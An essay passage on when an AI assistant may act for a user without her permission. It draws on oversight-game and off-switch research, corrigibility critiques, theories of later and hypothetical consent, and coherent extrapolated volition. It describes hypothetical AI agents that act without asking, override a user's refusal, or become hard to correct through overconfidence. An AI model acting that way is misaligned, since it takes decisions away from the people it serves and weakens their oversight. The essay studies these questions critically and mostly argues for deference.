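A question can also be a warning, if the person recognises it as one. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot about to fetch an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the bracket is giving way, so going ahead would have a payoff of −840. The operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard and a 70% chance of a safe retrieval worth +430, which averages +49, so she would say yes if asked. The robot predicts this and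 goes ahead without asking, since asking would reduce the payoff by 100, and the load falls. If they both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, its question would lead her to stop it. This is a good reason for assistants not to ask about everything, because if Ana gets a request every day, she can't tell which one is the warning.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) trains an agent and its overseer together. The agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the overseer chooses whether to trust it or check. Language models played both roles in scenarios such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The researchers had marked the risky steps and set the penalties, so the result shows that agents can learn this division of labour, but not that they can find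 the risks unaided.

Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the person doesn't lose by it. One condition is that the person's and the agent's incentives are linked in a particular way, for example because they share the same goal. Another is that being asked more often doesn't benefit the person in ways that the shared part of their incentives leaves out. But if consent has value of its own, being asked might give her such a benefit, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant whose goal leaves that value out.

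### Mistaken helpers and harm that can't be undone

All these models use the helper's own estimates, which may be wrong. If Ana's assistant gives the transfer a 95% chance of being good when the true figure is 50%, it will see little reason to ask her. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raised this objection to the off-switch game soon after the game appeared. The robot defers because it is uncertain in the right way, so a mistaken belief can remove its reason to defer just when someone needs to correct it. Gleave gives the example of an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may conclude that you are biased against admitting you like vanilla. Carey would prefer a system that follows a shutdown command as long as one small, checked part of it works, even if its other beliefs are wrong.

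A robot with no idea what people want can't choose sensible acts to propose, so making it doubt everything doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot is hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. Its confidence should match how often it is right, and Pathak and Krishna's results suggest that outside measurement is a better guide to how often that is than a model's self-reports.

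A helper could learn how good its forecasts are by acting and seeing how people react. If it moves a thousand savers' money and 400 complain, it knows it was too confident and can move the money back. This doesn't work for harm that nobody can repair. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that trial-and-error methods depend on the assumption that no catastrophe can happen. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), describes an agent that asks a human mentor whenever a situation is unfamiliar. Under standard assumptions, it does nearly as well as the mentor and needs less and less help. The proof assumes that the agent can recognise unfamiliar situations, which is harder to achieve in practice.

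### Why a price is not a permission

Subtracting w from the value of acting without asking has a flaw that better estimates wouldn't fix. A large enough benefit outweighs any w, so Ana would lose her say over the decisions that matter most to her. If w is 5, the assistant leaves her £10,000 alone, because acting is worth 4 − 5 = −1. If the stakes were ten times as high, acting would be worth 40 − 5 = 35, and the assistant would move the money without asking.

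Some recent models instead make permission a condition for acting. In *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an agent can stay silent, ask, offer a suggestion or act. While it doesn't know whether it has authorisation, it may not act, but it can ask for it. New evidence about the user changes what the agent believes but not what it may do, so a year of studying Ana's spending would bring the assistant no closer to having her permission. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gets a similar result by ranking an agent's goals in strict order, with deference to people above success at the task, so no amount of success can make up for a failure to defer.

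Whether waiting is worth the delay also depends on what the question is for. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, separates requests for a fact, such as which of two files the user means, from requests for permission, such as whether to delete a file for good. An agent may be able to work out a fact on its own, but it can't get permission that way. The value-of-information models mostly deal with requests for facts.

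If Ana's assistant may act only with her permission, it still has to decide when and how often to ask. In the worked example, asking today and then again in a year if she refuses is worth about 4.9, slightly more than asking only in a year. That assumes her second answer doesn't depend on her first. But the more often the assistant asks, the more likely Ana is to say yes by mistake. If it asked every week while she still had a 40% chance of answering wrongly each time, she would have a 92% chance of approving a bad transfer by the fifth week.

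## Can consent given afterwards justify help given before?

An assistant that needs Ana's permission to move her money might move it today and hope that her agreement next year will make the transfer permissible. Gerald Dworkin's parental wager relies on later agreement in a similar way. He called this "future-oriented consent" in 1972, but he was thinking only of parents and children and, as Chwang notes, he never developed the idea.

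The view that later consent can justify earlier help appeals to people who dislike paternalism but approve of some acts that look paternalistic, such as grabbing a man who is about to step onto a broken bridge. If the man's later consent can justify grabbing him, nobody has to argue that other people may overrule him for his own good.

### Carter's conditions

Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, turned the suggestion into a general theory that covers adults too. She started from rights. If Ana has a right to leave her money where it is, anyone who interferes needs to explain why her right doesn't stop them, and Carter's explanation is that Ana consents. Donald VanDeVeer's reply, *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), sets out her conditions, of which at least one must hold:

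- Before the interference, the person explicitly consents to it.
- After the interference, she explicitly consents to it.
- After the interference, she is disposed to consent, either when someone asks her or when she receives a relevant piece of information.

Carter's earlier thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), adds that the disposition to consent may depend on someone correcting a logical error. It holds that interference is justified only if the person consents or is disposed to consent. That consent or disposition is also sufficient, unless the helper produced it by "warping" the person's preferences, as in brainwashing, or she consents only because she lacks information or has made a logical error.

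The third condition makes the theory much more permissive than it first appears. Suppose the assistant moves Ana's money tonight. Tomorrow she knows nothing about the transfer or about inflation, but she would say yes if someone explained both. Carter's condition then holds even though Ana has said nothing. If she would need a year of reading before agreeing, the condition less clearly holds, because a year of reading is more than a piece of information.

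A disposition that Ana never acts on is also close to hypothetical consent. It shows that she would agree, but she hasn't released the assistant from anything. Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, argues that attempts to base hard paternalism on consent tend to be either incoherent or morally weak, and that the few exceptions ultimately rely on the benefit to the person. Pope would prefer policymakers to weigh that benefit openly against the loss of liberty.

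Carter's claim that consent is necessary is the easier half to reject. Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, imagines Billy, a four-year-old who would eat only ice cream if he could. His father withholds the ice cream until Billy eats his vegetables. If a bus kills Billy before he is old enough to judge this policy, or if he grows up too stubborn to see the point, his father still seems to have done the right thing. Husak thinks the policy is justified because it is reasonable. It interferes very little, health is clearly valuable, and the threat will probably work. Billy is also badly placed to decide for himself, and parents have a special duty to look after their children.

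The man at the bridge may not agree later either. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, which discusses Mill's views, the rescuers were justified even if the man condemns them afterwards, provided they didn't know at the time that he would object. But once he has objected, they may not stop him again.

So a helper can sometimes be justified without later consent. Later consent might still be enough to justify the help when the person gives it, and most of the debate has been about whether it is.

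### Giving up a right after the event

VanDeVeer mainly objects that a person who can give up a right keeps it until she does. If Ana has a right today that nobody move her money, her agreement next year cannot change what she was entitled to when the assistant acted. In a passage Chwang quotes, VanDeVeer finds it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could change her earlier rights, and he wonders whether it would require causes that work backwards in time.

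Tziporah Kasachkoff made a similar point about theft. If someone steals my property and I later approve, my approval doesn't turn the theft into borrowing. Gunderson (2008) reports her example in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* and adds that rights would protect people very little if everyone had to wait and see whether the owner consented afterwards.

Chwang bases his reply on his view that consenting means not minding, or giving up the right to complain. He thinks this attitude makes consent given beforehand effective, and a person can have the same attitude afterwards. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper in a dissertation and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no particular wish for the student to cite it, but he didn't mind and said so. Giving permission in this way doesn't seem to require backward causation.

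The same account helps Chwang with cases in which someone is glad of an act but hasn't consented to it. VanDeVeer used the traveller whom a gang kept off a doomed plane as a counterexample to later consent, and Kasachkoff asked in the title of a 1994 article whether gratitude makes paternalism okay. Chwang answers that both are attacking gratitude rather than later consent. The traveller and the owner of the bag with the scorpion in it are glad but haven't given later consent, so neither case shows that later consent is worthless.

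Husak agrees that being glad isn't consenting, but he draws the opposite lesson, because he thinks Dworkin was only talking about gladness. In his example, his wife leaves him for another man and breaks his heart, but he later marries someone he loves more and comes to think his first wife did him a favour. Even so, if the division of their property depended on whether he had consented to the separation, she couldn't claim that he now had.

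Chwang shows that later consent makes sense as an attitude, but this doesn't establish that it makes the earlier act permissible. People can only give up a claim they have. If Ana lends her sister £20 and later tells her to keep it, her sister no longer owes the money, but she did owe it until then. Similarly, if Ana gives up her complaint against the assistant next year, this suggests that she had one, and so that the assistant wronged her. If she had consented beforehand, she would have had no complaint to give up. Chwang tentatively suggests that later consent might be a kind of forgiveness, and forgiveness normally implies that there was a wrong.

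Chwang has another argument that later events can matter to what someone may do now. A bank lends a customer money today because she will pay it back later with interest. But the bank has also agreed to the loan. A customer who took the money from the vault, intending to repay it, would be more like Ana's assistant.

### Lightning, and what a helper can expect

VanDeVeer also objected that the person may never get the chance to consent. Suppose the assistant moves Ana's money and lightning kills her the following week, before she can consent. If her later consent would have justified the transfer, then whether the assistant acted rightly depended on whether she happened to live long enough to give it.

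Chwang replies that an act can be judged either by what actually happens or by what the person acting could reasonably expect. Someone who saves a drowning child who grows up to be another Hitler acts wrongly by the first standard but rightly by the second. The philosopher John Davis had used much the same distinction in an earlier defence of later consent.

Chwang argues that earlier and later consent should be judged by the same standard, but he doesn't say which standard is correct. To compare them, he imagines a patient who refuses surgery and malicious meddlers who trick her surgeon into believing she agreed.

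| Standard | Surgeon tricked into thinking the patient had agreed | Helper whose subject dies before agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| What in fact happens | Acts wrongly, because she had refused | Acts wrongly, because she never agreed |
| What the helper could reasonably expect | Acts rightly, because the evidence showed consent | Acts rightly, because she was very likely to agree |

Bad luck can undermine both earlier and later consent if we judge them by what happens, but neither if we judge them by what the helper could expect. VanDeVeer's objection therefore works only if we judge later consent by the first standard and earlier consent by the second.

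This is a good reply to the lightning objection, but it creates a difficulty for helpers, who can't know today what will happen. Suppose the assistant looks after a hundred savers who have all refused the transfer. It correctly estimates that each has a 90% chance of agreeing within a year, and it moves everyone's money. By the first standard, about ninety of the transfers will be permissible and about ten wrong, and the assistant can't tell in advance which. By the second, all hundred are permissible if a 90% chance is high enough, including the transfers for the ten or so people who never agree.

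Consent hardly seems to justify moving the money of someone who refuses before the transfer and still objects years later. Chwang accepts that, by the second standard, "strictly speaking, consent conveys no power at all", and that the helper's authority comes from the justified expectation of consent. For a helper deciding now, relying on later consent therefore amounts to following the forecast rule, and has the same problems.

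The comparison with the surgeon is also inexact. Most people would say that the surgeon isn't to blame, but that the patient was still wronged, because somebody operated on her after she refused. So a reasonable mistake seems to excuse the surgeon without giving her permission. The surgeon could also have checked her belief by asking the patient again before the operation. If Ana's assistant checks by asking Ana, Ana will say no.

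Chwang thinks a helper can sometimes predict later consent very accurately. In his example, Mill's bridge, the man will almost certainly not mind that someone pulled him back. The example is convincing, but it doesn't show much about Ana, because the man hasn't refused anything.

### Which opinion counts

People can also change their minds more than once. Suppose Ana is annoyed by the transfer at first, approves of it after a year, and regrets it two years later when she decides she should have kept control of her savings. Kasachkoff asked how a defender of later consent should treat someone like this, and whether there is a limit to how often a person's change of mind can change the verdict on a past act.

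Chwang again answers that earlier consent has the same problem. A patient can change her mind repeatedly before an operation, and the surgeon shouldn't always follow her latest answer, because she may have refused while sober and then agreed while drunk. Joel Feinberg proposed following the most voluntary of a person's decisions. Dworkin suggested following an earlier consent if the person explicitly meant it to override later objections.

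Chwang doubts that either proposal always works. He imagines a creature that likes wearing its red hat, except during one five-minute spell of lucidity, when it decides the hat is demeaning and orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. He isn't sure whether they should obey.

Chwang treats distorted memories in the same way. Peter Gardner had warned that people remember their childhoods as better than they were and make light of what they suffered, so adults may approve too readily of how their parents treated them. Chwang points out that people can be just as unrealistic about the future. For example, a patient may agree to an operation because she hasn't thought about how much it will hurt.

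These comparisons show that changes of mind don't rule out later consent as a justification, but later consent is still harder to rely on than prior consent. A surgeon whose patient is wavering can postpone the operation until the patient gives a settled answer. A helper who relies on later consent has to predict all of the person's later opinions, the last of which may be fifty years away, and decide which one matters. Chwang agrees that allowing later consent gives a helper more to consider, but he thinks it should.

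### Don Juan

The most serious objection to relying on later consent concerns rape. If Don Juan has sex with women who refuse, he commits rape, no matter how reliable the prediction he acts on that they will change their attitude afterwards.

Chwang first replies that readers probably imagine the women coming to welcome what happened, which would be gratitude and not consent. If a woman instead never welcomes it but doesn't mind afterwards, he thinks Don Juan was "arguably" permitted to go ahead. This reply fails because she refused and he ignored her. Her later feelings may affect whether she wants him punished, but it is very hard to believe that they make his act permissible.

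Chwang's second reply accepts that Don Juan acts wrongly and argues that sex needs special rules. Suppose a woman agrees on Monday to have sex on Tuesday, but refuses when Tuesday comes. If Don Juan goes ahead, that is also rape, yet nobody concludes that earlier consent is always worthless. Chwang thinks both cases show that refusal typically outweighs consent from another time when something as intimate as sex is involved. By contrast, if he agreed to sell his Beatles albums tomorrow for $50 and then changed his mind, he thinks that change would deserve less protection.

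This reply is better because it shows that the Don Juan case isn't a problem only for later consent, since a present refusal defeats earlier consent too. But it also means that later consent can justify much less, because people who want to justify paternalism mostly need it when someone is refusing. Later consent could still justify the student's citation, which Chwang had not forbidden.

Sex is also probably not as special as Chwang needs it to be. Sun's *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (2025) describes a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting whether people will like their results, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. Sun thinks the surgeon still seriously wronged him.

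Chwang could reply that the patient is only glad, so Sun changes the example. In the new version, the patient is upset, though not enough to press charges, and after a few years he no longer minds. Chwang's account seems to imply that the surgeon did nothing wrong, which Sun finds implausible. Chwang could still say that nobody would have expected the patient to stop minding, but a surgeon who correctly predicted it would have acted no better.

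The Beatles albums are a better comparison for Ana's savings than sex or surgery because albums, like savings, are only property. But that example may involve a contract, which would give the buyer a claim that consent alone wouldn't. It also involves a present refusal that conflicts with an earlier agreement, whereas Ana has never agreed to the transfer.

The criminal law rejects Don Juan's defence. Witmer-Rich (2011) writes in *It's Good to be Autonomous* that British and American criminal law gives no weight to consent after the fact, except in a few minor property offences. In one such case, in 1908, a Georgia court overturned a man's conviction for riding a mule without permission. The owner had told him to take a whipping or pay for the animal, and he had paid. The court treated this settlement as consent after the fact, but only because it regarded the offence as a private wrong.

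Witmer-Rich, building on work by Peter Westen, uses the law to test theories of why consent matters. If consent matters because people are the best judges of their own interests, as Mill held, courts should take later consent very seriously. People usually know more about how an event affected them once it is over, just as they can judge a film better after seeing it. But if consent matters because it lets people control what happens to them, later consent can't serve that purpose, since nobody can control what has already happened. Chwang's comparisons don't remove this difference between earlier and later consent.

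### Why a present refusal wins

Control explains why later consent is weak, but it doesn't fully explain why a refusal today should defeat consent given yesterday, since the person controlled that too. Dougherty (2013) uses two cases to ask this question in *Fickle consent*.

Alfred has long wanted an earring and has booked Dougherty to pierce his ear. On the morning of the appointment, he worries that he isn't cool enough to wear one and cancels. He always loses his nerve like this and regains it afterwards, so Dougherty knows Alfred will later say it would have been fine to go ahead. In another case, Bethany told Dougherty last week that he could take a shortcut across her lawn. Yesterday she withdrew permission because she wrongly believes he stole her garden gnome. Dougherty can prove who the real thief is, so he knows she will later say it would have been fine for him to cross.

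Dougherty thinks piercing the ear or crossing the lawn would clearly be wrong. He is mainly interested in why present refusal defeats past consent, and he doesn't assume that future consent exists. But both cases also test the idea of future consent, because he stipulates that Alfred and Bethany will approve.

His rule is that we must respect a person's present refusal even if she consented earlier. The rule doesn't apply to binding contracts, such as a lease that a landlord can't cancel at will. More important considerations can outweigh it, so he could run across Bethany's lawn to escape a violent mob. It also applies only if the person is in a suitable state of mind when she refuses, so Odysseus's crew may ignore him when he has gone mad from the Sirens' song and begs them to untie him.

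It is harder to say what the crew should do if the song leaves Odysseus calm and rational but changes what he wants. Dougherty thinks they should untie him, because otherwise they would be kidnapping a rational person. When he polled the audience at a philosophy conference, they voted 27 to 10 that the crew could keep him tied up. So philosophers disagree about how much a person's present refusal counts when an outside influence has temporarily changed her preferences.

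Dougherty argues that autonomy doesn't explain the rule, because Alfred governs himself whether others follow his past decisions or his present ones. Promises show this, since Alfred can't cancel one just by changing his mind. Dougherty therefore defends the rule by its general effects. If consent were as binding as a promise, people would be stuck with their mistakes. For example, someone who gives his boyfriend permission to enter his home at any time needs to be able to withdraw it if the relationship goes bad.

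The rule is also easier to follow correctly. A helper can usually ask someone whether she agrees now, but may have to rely on disputed memories to find out whether she agreed last week, and on what conditions. If past consent were decisive, a man accused of rape could claim that he reasonably believed the woman had agreed earlier in the evening and couldn't take it back.

Dougherty briefly says that a rule based on future consent would lead to mistakes, because the future is hard to predict. The point about excuses seems to apply even more strongly to such a rule. If a man claims that a woman agreed earlier, other people might have heard her agree, but nobody could have heard consent she hasn't given yet.

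A defender of later consent could object that this argument weakens as forecasts improve, and that in Alfred's case there is no mistake to avoid. Dougherty would answer that a good rule can apply even when breaking it would do no harm. He admits that this needs support from a wider moral theory on which a rule's usefulness gives people a reason to follow it. Someone who rejects such theories has to explain Alfred's case another way.

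Sun offers another explanation, based on the body. In a video that went viral in 2013, a woman called Jessica stands at the edge of a cliff before a bungee fall of about a hundred metres. She is terrified and repeatedly tells her boyfriend Clayton not to push her. He promises that he won't, then pushes her and laughs. A later interview revealed that she had told him that morning, "If I can't jump, you need to push me". She also said she was glad he had done it.

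Clayton therefore had Jessica's consent beforehand and her approval afterwards, but not her agreement at the time. Sun argues that Clayton seriously wronged her, partly because she couldn't have known that morning how she would feel at the edge. Similarly, someone who agrees to wear a certain dress to a gala in a year may know everything about the dress but not how her body or taste will have changed by then.

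Sun's main reason is that consent protects a person's bodily integrity as well as her autonomy. Respecting her autonomy means giving priority to what she values when she is calm, which in Jessica's case probably favours the push. Bodily integrity concerns how she experiences her body at that moment. On this view, no one has the authority to stop her future self from protecting her body.

This leads Sun to disagree with Dougherty about a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop. Dougherty thinks it plausible that the surgeon may continue, because pain and fear have distorted the patient's judgement. Sun thinks continuing would be a violation, because fear is a good reason to withdraw consent. If a woman becomes too frightened to go through with sex, her fear doesn't entitle her partner to ignore her. Sun adds that wrongly going ahead is usually worse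 than wrongly stopping, so it should be easier to withdraw consent than to give it. This argument is less convincing when stopping halfway through an operation would kill the patient.

Sun accepts that helpers may sometimes override a refusal. Suppose a woman has told her family to get her treatment if she ever becomes suicidal. They may be right to commit her to hospital while she begs them not to. But Sun thinks their guilt afterwards is appropriate, because they have overridden something that matters. A helper can therefore do the best thing available and still owe the person an apology, even if she later thanks them.

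Sun limits the argument to serious interference with people's bodies, so it doesn't cover Ana's savings. Sun even accepts that people can sometimes give irrevocable consent over property, as when they give a gift. Dougherty's rule does cover Ana's savings, as it covers Bethany's lawn.

### Respecting a wish from another time

Davis, writing before Dougherty and Sun, denies that respecting someone's autonomy always means following what she wants at the time. People celebrate events long after they happen, and he thinks they can also respect a wish long before or after the person has it. When two of a person's wishes conflict, Davis looks for a third wish about which of the two should take priority.

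A woman who writes a living will, for example, may want doctors to follow it even if dementia later changes what she asks for. She has this third wish early because her competence is declining, whereas a child, whose competence is growing, has it only as an adult, when he decides that his parents should have ignored his protests about the dentist. According to Davis, we respect the autonomy of both by following the third wish, although neither has it at the time of treatment.

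This gives him an answer to anyone who says that only present wishes count. Dougherty himself agrees that a person's past decisions can be as much her own as her present ones. But even if other wishes can matter, it doesn't follow that they override a competent refusal. Unlike the child at the dentist, Alfred is as competent on the morning of the appointment as he will be a week later, only more nervous. Jessica's case is closer to the child's if terror made her briefly incompetent, and she had told Clayton that morning which of her wishes to follow.

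Davis and Sun disagree most clearly about dementia. Suppose a woman signs a directive asking doctors to end her life if she becomes incompetent, but once she is incompetent, she wants to go on living. If she also wanted the directive to override what she might say later, Davis's view gives doctors a reason to follow it. Sun thinks killing her would be seriously wrong. Even if the directive expresses her autonomy better than her present wish to live, Sun's view still explains why that wish matters.

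The view fits children best, and it does little to justify moving Ana's money, because she is competent to decide about a savings account. She may also tell the assistant to follow what she says now, even if she would later disagree. If she says a year later that it should have ignored her, she has given two conflicting answers about which of her wishes should take priority, and the assistant would need some further reason to prefer the later answer.

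## How far may a helper go beyond what a person says they want?

Ana's assistant could move the money without waiting for her agreement, reasoning that she would say yes today if she knew about inflation, so moving it gives her what she really wants. People often reason this way. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they had seen what you saw. This is extrapolation, which means inferring from what a person wants now what they would want if they knew more or had thought for longer.

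*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an extremely powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes largely agree. Although Ana's assistant doesn't have to combine the wishes of billions of people, the paper starts with a single man whose problem is much like hers.

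### Fred and the boxes

Fred wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but you know it is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's decision is to take box A and his "volition" is to have box B. Fred would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was, and once he opened A, he would wish he had picked B.

Yudkowsky lists six things a helper could do, and each has a rough equivalent for Ana.

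| Fred's helper could | Ana's assistant could |
|---|---|
| Advise him to ask for box B | Send her a message about the 4% account |
| Open both boxes and let him look | Show her what £10,000 will buy in ten years with and without interest |
| Hand him box B | Move her money |
| Destroy box A with a flamethrower | Close the account that pays no interest |
| Quietly move the diamond into box A | Quietly persuade her bank to pay 4% on the account she has |
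| Let him make the mistake, so that he learns to take care | Leave her money alone and let her find out |

Yudkowsky doesn't rank these. The first two leave the decision with the person and take only a moment when the person is present and willing to listen.

Swapping the diamond is the oddest option, because Fred gets both the box he asked for and what he hoped to find in it. But he will think he guessed right, and may trust his next guess too much. The swap also depends on the helper being right about why he asked for box A. If Ana avoids interest for religious reasons, she would object to earning 4% in her old account as much as to the transfer, but would be less likely to notice the interest.

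### Spread, muddle and distance

Fred's case is easy because one fact would change his mind. Yudkowsky uses three terms for what makes other cases harder.

Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. For example, there might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can predict it more precisely than that. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Ana's wishes would be muddled if she would be angry with the assistant for moving her money and just as angry with it for letting her lose £400.

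Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, Ana would readily agree once someone explained. At a medium distance, she would need a lot of education and argument, such as a year of reading, before she agreed to the transfer and it seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible even after an explanation.

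Yudkowsky thinks that when spread and muddle are too great, a machine should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess. Ana's assistant can ask her instead.

### Where a friend should stop

Yudkowsky argues that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky sets this limit because he thinks people are unreliable at extrapolating and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He allows exceptions, such as parents and children.

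This limit rules out moving Ana's money because of what she would think after a year of reading. It is less clear what the limit allows if she would agree after a two-line message that nobody has sent her. Bringing the lemonade seems fine, since your friend can put it back and never said anything against it. But Ana gave an instruction, and the assistant can easily send the message. If she agrees, the assistant has her consent and no longer needs to extrapolate. If she refuses, the assistant was wrong to think the distance was short. So when a person can answer, extrapolation is most useful for deciding what to suggest and for filling gaps in her request.

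Software has no evolved urge to meddle, and the assistant may predict Ana better than her friends can. But Yudkowsky also thinks nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. The same distrust seems to apply to an assistant, especially one whose maker earns a commission.

Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that machines should always obey. Suppose someone gives Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous but grants it when he insists, and the wish kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him. But refusing to carry out a wish is different from acting against it. If Ana told the assistant to send her savings to an obvious fraudster, it could refuse, and her money would stay where it was.

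### "Stop" and "do this"

A machine that understood people far better than they understand themselves might predict what they would come to want far in the future. Yudkowsky thinks it should give those wishes much more weight as warnings than as recommendations. He imagines an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. That would probably be a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake.

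Part of his explanation is that the machine needs less agreement to rule out one narrow set of futures than to steer everyone into one, because ruling one out leaves all the others open.

Suppose the assistant predicts that a much older and wiser Ana would approve of the transfer for reasons she can't follow today. Under this rule, her approval would count for very little. If the older Ana would be horrified, that would count for much more, even if today's Ana couldn't understand why. The rule makes the assistant more cautious about moving her money.

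But "stop" can also mean restraining people, as the machine does in the cheesecake example. By the same reasoning, if a distant Ana would treasure her old bank statements, the assistant could prevent today's Ana from shredding them. It would be controlling what she does with her own papers because of a preference she doesn't have and can't understand.

Wording alone doesn't determine what counts as a warning either, since "move the money" can be rephrased as "don't leave the money idle". A better test, based on Yudkowsky's point about open futures, is how many options remain. If Ana has fifty accounts to choose from, ruling out one leaves her forty-nine, while choosing one for her rules out the other forty-nine. But by that test "don't leave the money idle" is a warning, because it rules out only the account she has chosen. A rule meant to make the assistant cautious would then give it a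 reason to override her.

### When doing nothing also causes harm

Listening mainly for "stop" makes most sense if stopping does no harm. Yudkowsky relies on a similar assumption when he discusses whether the programmers should switch their AI on. Until they do, he writes, they can always say no, and humanity will be no worse off than before. Yet he also expects that careless developers will probably destroy humanity if nobody builds a safe system first, which would mean that saying no could be disastrous.

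A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the assistant has an unexplained warning against the 4% account, with a 10% chance of being right. If it is right, following it saves Ana £1,000. If staying where she is cost her nothing, following the warning would gain her £100 on average, so even a doubtful warning would be worth following. But if the warning is wrong, staying put costs her £400 in interest over the year, so following it loses her £260 on average (0.1 × £1,000 − 0.9 × £400).

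Later in the essay, Yudkowsky reduces the rule to one that the system might eventually adopt. He worries that if the first version of the AI needs too much agreement before it can change, it will be too hard to replace the programmers' initial design with something better. A bias towards "stop" also protects any mistakes in what is already in place.

So the asymmetry holds only in a weaker form than a general preference for doing nothing. When nobody can check the reasons for a prediction, a helper should prefer whatever keeps more options open. That often means waiting, but if Ana's bank were about to collapse and her savings weren't insured, it would mean moving the money somewhere she could get it back. The assistant would still need some justification for acting against her instruction.

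### Consent that nobody gave

The assistant might answer that an informed Ana would give permission. Philosophers have argued about this kind of answer mostly in connection with John Rawls, who defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Ronald Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". (He is not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about paternalism.)

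In his example, two people are playing poker when they discover, in the middle of a hand, that a card is missing. One wants to abandon the hand. The other refuses because he is about to win. He would have agreed to abandon such hands if someone had raised the matter before the game, but that doesn't commit him now. Mentioning that imaginary agreement only points out that abandoning the hand is fair and sensible, which anyone could argue without it.

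Dworkin also imagines owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. On Wednesday, nobody can make him sell it for $100 on the grounds that he would have accepted that price on Monday. Ana's case is the reverse, since she would agree if she knew more. But in both cases someone uses the agreement a person would have given in different circumstances to override their actual refusal.

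He makes an exception for a man whom a doctor finds unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, even if he later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. The man lost nothing by not being asked, because he would have agreed at that time and in those circumstances. The exception doesn't cover Ana, who has said no.

Judith Thomson made a related objection in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). As Enoch presents it, if the patient would agree because she wants to live, her wish to live justifies the transfusion, and the imaginary consent adds nothing.

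Enoch accepts that permission can depend on the patient's deeper reasons, but he denies that this makes her hypothetical consent irrelevant. In his analogy, different substances may dissolve in water because of different physical structures, but a biologist may need to know only that they dissolve. Similarly, a doctor may need to know only that a patient would agree, whether because she fears death, trusts doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper.

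This reply leaves room for hypothetical consent to matter, but doesn't show that it does. To show that, Enoch looks at why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose. He compares two unconscious patients who need transfusions to survive but would refuse them if awake. One is a Christian Scientist who rejects them on religious grounds, and the other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the one who fears needles, but he isn't sure about the Christian Scientist.

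He argues that the two cases differ because the Christian Scientist identifies with her refusal, while the other patient would like to be rid of his fear. Treating her would attack something central to who she is. Thomson suggested that if it is wrong to treat such a patient, it is wrong because treatment would be bad for the patient. Enoch disagrees, because the patient might accept that she would be better off alive and still think the transfusion forbidden.

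Hypothetical consent can matter when the concern is nonalienation, meaning living by one's deeper commitments. The relevant consent should be what the person would give under conditions that bring out those commitments and filter out wishes the person disowns. This explains why the doctor may treat the patient who fears needles, even though the patient would have refused.

Hypothetical consent can't replace actual consent when the concern is sovereignty, or having the final say. Enoch imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. Having salt isn't one of his deep commitments, but if he insists, the decision is his, and what he would have chosen in other circumstances is irrelevant. In the same way, Ana has the final say over her savings.

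Enoch also discusses an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent it if you took the book without asking. The assistant might be in the borrower's position. For such cases, Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser to the person would want others to do, given how the person actually is. In Ana's case, this means asking what an informed Ana would want the assistant to do now that the real Ana has refused. The informed Ana may well want the 4% and still want an assistant that follows instructions.

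*Rights and Wronging*, a set of notes by the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, limits hypothetical consent more simply. Hypothetical consent can count when nobody can reasonably get actual consent, and it then takes priority over the person's interests. A doctor would therefore have to withhold a transfusion that an unconscious Jehovah's Witness would have refused, even if it would be better for her. But hypothetical consent can't replace actual consent when asking is permissible and little trouble. This limit fits most of the cases well, including Ana's.

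### Correcting a fact and predicting new values

Arbital separates three ways extrapolation can correct what a person wants. The person might know more facts, consider more arguments or understand themselves better. Your friend needs only a fact about the refrigerator. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. Someone who wants to ban green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might change their mind if they saw how bitter they feel towards people who wear them. The Confused Golem made this last kind of mistake.

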